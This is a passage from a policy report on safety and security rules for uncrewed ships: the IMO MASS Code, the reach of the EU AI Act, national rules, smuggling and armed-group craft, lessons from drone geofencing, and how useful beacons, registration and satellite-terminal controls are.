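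An owner can also avoid some clauses more easily than others. Part II applies to every ship under the code and covers fallback states, operational limits, record-keeping and cutting off a compromised centre. The clauses on authenticated sources, an independent override and tamper-proof storage ashore are in Part III, where the flag State may agree to waive whole chapters. Waivers make sense for some ships, since a ship that never uses a remote link has little need for the connectivity chapter. Part II still calls for measures against unauthorised access, but in even more general terms.

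The ship's certificate has a box for each chapter of Part III, so a port inspector can see which chapters the flag State applied, but not how strictly it applied them. The standard certificate for an operations centre allows less discretion because it includes a declaration of compliance with the chapters on connectivity and remote operations, with no box to leave blank.

The flag State may also accept a different approval process. IMO rules often give flag States this kind of discretion. In May the committee agreed to bring forward work on guidelines for provisions that mandatory instruments leave "to the satisfaction of the Administration", meaning the flag State's maritime authority. The MASS Code is not mandatory, so those guidelines will probably not cover it yet.

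### How the EU's AI Act reaches a ship

EU law affects AI on ships indirectly. For example, an EU-flagged container ship might have a radar that uses machine learning to sort echoes into ships, buoys and waves.

The Marine Equipment Directive (2014/90/EU) covers equipment that international treaties require a flag State to approve, including radar. An independent body must check the radar against the required standards before a ship may carry it.

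The second step is Article 6(1) of the AI Act, which sets two conditions for such AI to be "high-risk". The AI must be a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in the Act, or a safety component of such a product, and that law must require an independent assessment of the product. The directive is on the list, so if the radar software performs a safety function, it is high-risk.

That label normally brings detailed duties on risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight and cyber security. But Article 2(2) exempts certain groups of products, including ship equipment, from most of the Act, so the radar's manufacturer does not have to meet those duties directly.

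Article 105 still requires the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it works on international standards for ship equipment or adopts its own specifications under the directive. These requirements will affect the radar only once they are written into a standard that applies to radars, so the table marks them as implied. One of them, in Article 14, calls for a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state, which is close to a remote shutdown.

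The EU took the matter to IMO because IMO writes the main performance standards for ships' navigation equipment. The European Commission's *Union submission to the 111th session* (2026) contains a draft proposal for standards covering AI in navigation and communication equipment. The 27 member states and the Commission were to submit it jointly, because new IMO standards could alter EU law. The standards would apply only to AI whose failure could endanger people, property or the environment, and would cover much the same subjects as the Act's high-risk requirements. IMO's navigation sub-committee would write them over two sessions, in 2027 and 2028.

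The draft argues that IMO's framework for autonomous ships, then unfinished, would not give approving bodies enough to assess AI. The adopted text largely supports this. Under Chapter 10 of the MASS Code, software should be reliable, robust, explainable and free of unintended bias, but the chapter sets no test for any of these and covers bias in a single sentence.

The committee considered the EU's paper in May under "any other business". One view was that AI was an important issue but a proposal for new work at the next meeting would be premature. Another was that the work should also cover AI that companies use ashore. The committee noted the paper and invited governments and organisations to work with the paper's sponsors on a later proposal for a non-mandatory instrument on AI in safety-critical equipment. It neither agreed to start the work nor set a date, so standards by 2028 now look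 unlikely.

### What "high-risk" leaves out

The legal meaning of "high-risk" differs from the ordinary one. Radar software on a crewed container ship is legally high-risk, even though an officer can check its output by looking out of the window. Software that steers an uncrewed ship may fall outside the category, because SOLAS does not require any ship to carry an autonomous navigation system and it is therefore doubtful that the Marine Equipment Directive covers one.

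The EU's draft had a similar gap, because it covered bridge and radio equipment that SOLAS requires. The paper that reached the committee also mentioned "other ship systems", which might include the steering software. The survey boat is even further from the legal category, since SOLAS requires very little of its equipment. The Act also excludes AI used only for military purposes.

In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk AI. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July, according to a summary by the law firm Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The duties for AI in products under the listed EU laws now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems start on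 2 December 2027.

The delay probably has little direct effect on ship equipment, because Article 2(2) already exempts it from most of these duties. A change to the definition of "safety component" may matter more. The European Parliament's summary of its position describes a definition meant to cover fewer AI systems. A program that only saves fuel would probably fall outside both the old and new definitions, but software that suggests a course to a human navigator could be harder to classify.

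### National rules for smaller craft

National law matters most for the survey boat, and the rules differ widely.

The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) presents the MASS Code as a way to gain experience before a mandatory framework, but announces no US requirement to follow it. US law does not require the Coast Guard to inspect most small uncrewed craft that carry neither passengers nor freight. The federal AIS rule for commercial vessels generally starts at 65 feet, more than four times the length of the NOAA boat.

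The Coast Guard can still act case by case. A Captain of the Port may order a particular vessel to stay away or stop if it creates a hazard, and the July notice to West Coast operators hinted at this power. But such an order comes after someone has noticed the vessel, and it does not set requirements for what builders must install. The national standards for visibility and collision avoidance that the NTSB recommended in October would set such requirements if the Coast Guard accepts the recommendation, but they would not cover authenticated commands, geofences or tamper-evident logs.

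The third edition of Britain's Workboat Code has legal force and applies to workboats under 24 metres, including remotely operated ones. It requires a backup link that can put the boat into a safe state, so a new British survey boat must by law have a form of remote shutdown. The MASS Code does not cover this class of vessel.

Canada's policy covers different safeguards, mainly the beacon and the records, so an owner who wanted to sell the same boat in both countries would have to meet each set of rules separately.

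South Korea has a separate law on developing and commercialising autonomous ships, in force since January 2025. It works mainly by letting the government exempt operations in designated waters from the ordinary rules on ship safety and crewing. Builders can therefore test at sea legally, but the safeguards on each ship depend largely on the conditions officials attach to the approval. At IMO, South Korea has also proposed a three-stage plan for the experience-building phase, modelled on the one for ballast water rules.

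### Goals or fixed requirements?

Governments disagree about how detailed rules for autonomous ships should be. A goal-based rule states the required result and lets the builder choose the method, while a prescriptive rule specifies the method or a numerical requirement.

Supporters of goals can argue that a fixed requirement may quickly become outdated. If the MASS Code had specified signatures based on 256-bit elliptic curves, governments might already be discussing a change, which could take years in a mandatory code on the SOLAS cycle. Fixed numbers also suit some vessels but not others. A geofence margin of 102 metres is right for a light boat at 12 knots but useless for a 225-metre ship. One view at the May meeting was that the code should not create unintended barriers while the technology and experience with it are still developing.

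The main arguments for fixed requirements concern enforcement. The European Commission's draft argues that without a common standard, approving bodies must either refuse AI equipment or approve it on inconsistent criteria. An owner refused by one flag State can register the ship with a more lenient one, and the people at risk may live in a third country that had no part in either decision. Goal-based rules are also difficult for small administrations because they require officials who can judge an unfamiliar design. The session report records concern that many developing countries lack the technical expertise to oversee these ships.

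Voyage data recorders don't strongly support either side. The word "tamper-proof" is undefined, which supports the case for detailed rules, but the recorder that Hopcraft and colleagues altered also complied with a detailed technical standard that covered the wrong details.

Detailed standards also go out of date while other rules still refer to them. A footnote in the MASS Code cites the third revision of IMO's guidelines on cyber risk, although the same committee approved the fourth revision at the same session. The committee noted that references fall behind because industry standards and IMO rules change on different cycles. It then dropped its work on a procedure for updating such references, because nobody had submitted a proposal for two consecutive sessions.

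The rules could specify the tests a vessel must pass and leave the design open. For example, an inspector could check that a vessel refuses a recorded order after a power cut, whichever signature scheme it uses. A rule that no part of the hull may cross the boundary at full speed would apply equally to a boat and a ship, because each would need its own margin to pass. The treaty could then contain the duty, with the tests in a separate document that IMO can revise more quickly. IMO already does this for VDES, with a short rule in SOLAS and the performance standards in a resolution.

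Builders may design for a fixed test and neglect everything else, so the flag State should keep its power to demand more where the risk assessment calls for it. For a safeguard that people outside the ship rely on, such as a stop order or a boundary around a beach, a minimum test is still better than leaving each flag State to invent its own.

Work on some of these documents has begun. IMO's safety and facilitation committees are developing a voluntary maritime cyber code, with a target date of 2028. The code would be a natural place for tests of authenticated orders. Standards for beacons may take longer. In May, Austria and other governments proposed revising the guidelines for using AIS, which could have been a chance to agree on a signal for uncrewed vessels. The committee generally supported the aim of more reliable and consistent AIS information, but it declined to start the work and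 asked for a revised proposal.

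## Do the safeguards work against people who intend harm?

A technical standard affects only people who are willing to follow it or whom inspectors can reach. The five safeguards' effectiveness against someone who intends harm therefore depends mainly on how that person gets the vessel.

### Four ways to get a vessel

| Case | What helps | What the wrongdoer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider takes over a lawful vessel | All five safeguards | Use a stolen key, within its limits, until it expires |
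| The owner misuses a lawful vessel | A log whose fingerprints others hold, a beacon that the port checks, and any stop key that the owner does not control | Send genuine orders, redraw the boundaries or replace the controller |
| A thief steals a lawful vessel | Authenticated command, remote shutdown, the geofence and the beacon, while the original controller is in place | Tow the vessel away and replace the controller |
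| Somebody builds a vessel without safeguards | Nothing on board | Anything the vessel is physically capable of |

The safeguards work best against outsiders. Even an intruder who has taken over the operator's workstation cannot make the survey boat cross its boundary.

Authenticated command and geofencing do little to stop an owner who uses the boat to carry drugs across the bay, because the owner's orders are genuine and the owner can redraw any boundary that gets in the way. The tamper-evident log is more useful. If the insurer holds the log's cryptographic fingerprints, the owner cannot erase the record of the detour without detection, though somebody still needs a reason to ask for the log. A harbour authority could also put a physical seal on the connector used to change the outer boundary, as inspectors do with taxi meters.

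Someone who steals the boat cannot operate it without a valid key, and its beacon reveals its position. Once the thief replaces the controller, none of the safeguards work, so they mostly delay thieves.

Nearly all of the safeguards fail in the last case, a home-made craft, because the builder has to install them. Such a craft has no signature check and does not respond to a shutdown order. Only the beacons on other people's vessels still help, because they make a vessel that isn't transmitting easier to pick out.

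### Smuggling craft

The best-documented uncrewed smuggling craft is a semi-submersible, which travels with most of its hull below the surface. The Colombian navy announced its seizure in early July 2025. *Uncrewed and Under the Radar*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, says the navy captured it off Tayrona National Park on 2 July. But The Maritime Executive's *Colombian Navy Captures Unmanned Narco-Sub with Starlink Connection* (2025) reports that the navy found it in April, so 2 July may be the date of the announcement.

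The craft was empty. A navy spokeswoman said its owners were testing it, according to CBS News' *Drone "narco sub" — equipped with Starlink antenna — seized for the first time*. The navy attributed the craft to the Gulf Clan, Colombia's largest drug-trafficking group, and put its capacity at 1.5 tonnes of cocaine. RUSI cites an estimated range of 500 to 800 nautical miles, enough to reach Central America.

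Earlier finds include an uncrewed craft that the Colombian navy came across at an abandoned camp in November 2014 and three unfinished ones that Spanish police seized near Cádiz in mid-2022. Italian police announced in May 2024 that they had seized a small remote-controlled submarine. None of these accounts describes an uncrewed semi-submersible caught with drugs on board. RUSI considers it plausible that such craft already operate regularly undetected, but the same evidence also fits traffickers still testing the technology. Traffickers still use crews, and a semi-submersible that the French navy intercepted in the Atlantic on 17 November 2026 had two people on board.

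Traffickers have a strong incentive to remove the crew, because an uncrewed craft carries no witnesses and has room for more cargo. Three crew members weigh about 240 kilograms, and that weight of cocaine sells for $7.2 million at a US wholesale price of $30,000 a kilogram. RUSI counts roughly this sum as extra profit, without subtracting what the traffickers pay for the cocaine. Its commentary puts the cost of the control equipment at no more than $50,000. Even if regulation made the equipment ten times as expensive, it would cost only about 7% of the extra revenue from one trip.

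A captured or damaged uncrewed craft may still give forensic investigators ample clues, according to Savitz (2024) in *Uncrewed maritime vessels*, a paper for the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats (Hybrid CoE). Its software or operators may also detect an impending capture too late. A smuggler's craft is unlikely to carry a tamper-evident log, but it may contain a satellite terminal with an account and a payment history.

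### Attacks by armed groups

In a February 2025 study, UNIDIR verified 43 attacks by uncrewed craft between 2019 and 2024, with one in 2019 and at least 22 in 2024. All but two took place in the Black Sea, as part of Russia's war against Ukraine, or in the Red Sea, where the Houthi movement in Yemen attacked merchant ships.

Armed groups' use of uncrewed craft rose sharply in 2024. They typically used small, improvised craft, such as converted speedboats and fishing boats. UNIDIR also found several cases of uncrewed craft washing ashore, in places including Romania, Indonesia and Britain, with no indication of who had sent them or why.

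The count, which ends in 2024, relies on public reports and leaves out attacks that the researchers could not verify, so the real total is probably higher. It is still enough to show that the armed groups' boats mostly belong to the fourth case. A rule for makers of uncrewed vessels would not have applied to somebody converting an old fishing boat. State navies choose their own safeguards and intend the result when they attack a ship.

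This pattern could change as more uncrewed vessels come onto the market. Hijacked and stolen vessels may be missing from the record partly because few have been available to take. Savitz counted over 250 types of surface craft and over 200 underwater types in production or development. People have already repurposed commercial aerial drones as weapons, and UNIDIR sees signs of a similar change at sea.

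### What happened with aerial drones

DJI, a Chinese company that makes a large share of the world's consumer drones, introduced geofencing in 2013. Its drones would not fly in restricted zones, such as those around airports and prisons, unless the company unlocked them. On 13 January 2025 it began to replace these zones in the United States with warnings that the pilot can ignore. It had started the same change in Britain and parts of the EU a year earlier.

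The company gave several reasons. Regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight, and none had made geofencing compulsory in over a decade. Its maps of airport zones did not always match those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The locks also delayed legitimate flights, because a pilot with instant approval from the FAA's automated system could still have to wait for DJI staff to review an application manually. The company said these delays were worst for public safety agencies doing lifesaving work. The Verge's *DJI explains why it won’t stop drones from flying*, based on interviews with two DJI executives, noted that the company also stood to save staffing costs.

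DJI's former head of global policy, Brendan Schulman, warned that the change could have an "enormous impact", according to Popular Science's *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories*. DJI told critics that the European change had produced no evidence of increased risk, but published no figures with that statement. Neither claim is easy to check. DJI's most convincing reason is the delays, because they affected people who had already asked permission.

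DJI also said the system had always been for education, not enforcement, which fairly describes what such a geofence can do. It stops a tourist who does not know there is a prison nearby, but someone who wants to drop a package into the prison yard can buy or build a different drone.

DJI also argued that remote identification, a signal that most US drones must now broadcast, had made enforcement easier. Its policy chief, Adam Welsh, said the signal gives authorities "the tools needed to enforce existing rules", according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*. The FAA does not appear to have published the share of drones that comply, so outsiders can't tell how many drones authorities can identify this way. Sensors around a few airports could measure compliance by counting the drones that fly without a signal.

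One case from that month shows a gap in both measures. On 9 January 2025, a DJI drone damaged an aircraft that was fighting the Los Angeles wildfires. DJI's old geofences, which were still in place until four days later, did not prevent the collision. The Verge's *DJI will no longer stop drones from flying over airports* reports that the drone weighed under 250 grams and may have been exempt from remote identification, and that the FBI expected to have to work backwards to find the pilot. Investigators found him, and he pleaded guilty. One collision isn't enough to judge how often either measure works, but it shows that an exemption for light drones leaves out some that can damage an aircraft.

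### Where boats differ

| | Consumer drones | Small uncrewed boats | What follows for boats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Hundreds of thousands registered in the United States | Unknown, but probably far fewer | Officials could inspect a larger share |
| Cost | From a few hundred dollars | About $186,000 for the boat lost on Lake Erie | Safeguards add a smaller share to the price |
| Range | Usually less than an hour's flight | Days, weeks or even months at sea | The operator may be in another country |
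| Traffic | Little else flies that low, except near airports | Yachts, anglers and ferries share the water | A silent contact is more likely to be innocent |
| Policing | An officer can often walk to the pilot | A patrol boat may be hours away | The vessel itself has to do more to stay safe |

A converted speedboat costs much less than the research boat, so the price difference applies mainly to lawful buyers. The market also differs from the one for drones, where one company voluntarily put geofences on a large share of the world's drones and later removed most of the enforced zones in a single update. Uncrewed vessels have more than 300 suppliers, so no one company could do either. If governments want a boundary around a port to last, they have to require it. They should also supply the official map and a quick way to get permission, because the boundary could otherwise stop a rescue service's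 boat from reaching someone who is drowning.

### Measures outside the vessel

Registration works best on vessels that stay in lawful hands, because it links each one to an owner. It also has some effect on other vessels, because a lack of registration can justify investigating them. In the French case, The Straits Times' *France’s navy intercepts semi-submersible suspected of drug trafficking* (2026) reports that the navy found no drugs. The prosecutor cited the craft's location, lack of a flag, clandestine nature and items on board as grounds for arresting its two crew members. Colombia goes further and punishes the construction, sale, possession or use of semi-submersibles with up to 14 years in prison. Such a law lets police act against an empty craft that traffickers are still testing.

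Sales checks are easiest to apply to complete uncrewed vessels, which are expensive and come from few suppliers. A supplier could confirm the buyer's identity, record the intended use and report a resale. These checks would discourage a criminal from buying a survey boat, but smugglers and armed groups have mostly built or converted their own craft. Checks on parts would affect these groups only if they covered ordinary engines, radios and computers, which have millions of lawful buyers.

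Satellite terminals are a more promising place to intervene, because the provider can locate each one and switch it off. But people also trade terminals outside official channels. *Starlink, the Missing Piece for Colombian Narco-Submarines to Extend Range* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that on 17 March 2026 the Colombian navy found 110 Starlink antennas hidden in a contraband shipment on the Arauca River. Buyer checks would not cover terminals supplied this way. The antennas may not have been meant for smuggling craft, since many people in remote areas just want an internet connection.

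A provider could ask for a vessel's registration before it lets a terminal work far out at sea. Cutting off every unregistered terminal would be risky, because some belong to fishing crews who may need to call for help. It could also backfire, because a craft that can follow a stored route may carry on without a link, and the authorities would lose track of it. The provider should normally report the terminal's position to a coastguard under a court order and leave the connection on. This also makes it harder for the provider to abuse its power over a customer.

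Radar and patrol boats can enforce an exclusion zone whatever equipment the intruder carries. The main limit is time, because many uncrewed surface craft can exceed 40 knots, and at that speed a boat crosses a zone two nautical miles wide in three minutes. Patrol boats must already be on the water, or the port needs a physical barrier. Radar may also miss a low craft. The head of the Colombian navy said uncrewed semi-submersibles were difficult to track by radar. Such zones are expensive to watch, so they suit a few ports and terminals rather than a whole coast.

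Farther out, uncrewed patrol vessels can watch for longer than crewed ones. *Navy’s Unmanned Vessels Key to $81 Million Cocaine Seizure in Caribbean* (Williams, 2026) describes how one of them detected and tracked a suspected smuggling target for the US Navy on 16 October 2025. The navy has since extended these patrols with a $16.3 million order, according to a manufacturer's press release in Seapower Magazine, *Saildrone Voyager Helps Navy Seize $81M in Cocaine* (2026). The October detection was a success, but a US task force had already designated the target, so the patrol vessel did not have to pick it out of ordinary traffic unaided. Neither account includes the number of smugglers who passed the patrols unseen.

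### What silence can reveal

Beacons on lawful vessels can make that sorting easier. Suppose a port's radar shows 200 small craft, one of them hostile and not broadcasting. If every craft must broadcast and 95% of the lawful beacons work, about ten lawful craft won't be broadcasting either. The patrol then has 11 craft to check instead of 200, which at 20 minutes each takes less than four hours instead of about 67.

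The result is very different if only uncrewed vessels must broadcast. Suppose 20 of the 199 lawful craft are uncrewed and the other 179 are crewed boats without AIS. If one uncrewed boat has a broken beacon, the patrol has 181 silent contacts, and the rule has hardly narrowed the search. The inference works only if all craft in the area broadcast or cameras show which ones have nobody on board. A port could require all craft to broadcast inside a small zone and lend beacons to visitors.

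A missing beacon signal also no longer singles out a suspicious vessel when someone jams the beacons, because every vessel then goes silent. In the open ocean, there may be no radar to detect a vessel that isn't broadcasting, so nobody notices its silence. A hostile craft may instead broadcast a false identity. Signed reports would expose an identity copied by an outsider, but a stolen boat with its original controller would still sign correctly until the authority that certifies its identity marked it as stolen.

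Even when the inference works, ten of the 11 silent craft in the first example are innocent. Their silence is a good reason to call them, look at them or board them where the law allows, but not to fire on them, because a broken beacon should not put a fishing crew at risk of being killed. That risk is real. RUSI notes that US strikes on alleged drug-trafficking vessels reportedly killed at least 64 people between 2 September and 2 November 2025.

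### Do the rules burden only the law-abiding?

One objection is that rules meant to stop smuggling and attacks put the cost on people who were never going to do either. The owner of a survey boat will have to fit a beacon, pay for a survey and send the log's fingerprints to an insurer, but traffickers will do none of this. The record so far largely supports the objection, since most of the known smuggling craft and armed groups' boats were built or converted outside any system of approval.

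The best reply is that lawful vessels need the safeguards anyway, because they have accidents. The accidental collision on Lake Erie cost about $286,000 in all. If better safeguards added $5,000 to the price of each boat, preventing one such collision would cover the added cost for 57 boats. The same safeguards also protect against hijacking and theft at little extra cost, and help the authorities monitor traffic.

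That reply justifies requiring a stop order that can be sent by a second route, or a mast that other skippers can see, since both prevent accidents. It does not justify buyer checks or limits on satellite terminals, which are worthwhile only if they reduce crime. Governments could try those measures on one stretch of coast first, and count how many suspicious craft they reveal and how many lawful owners they delay.
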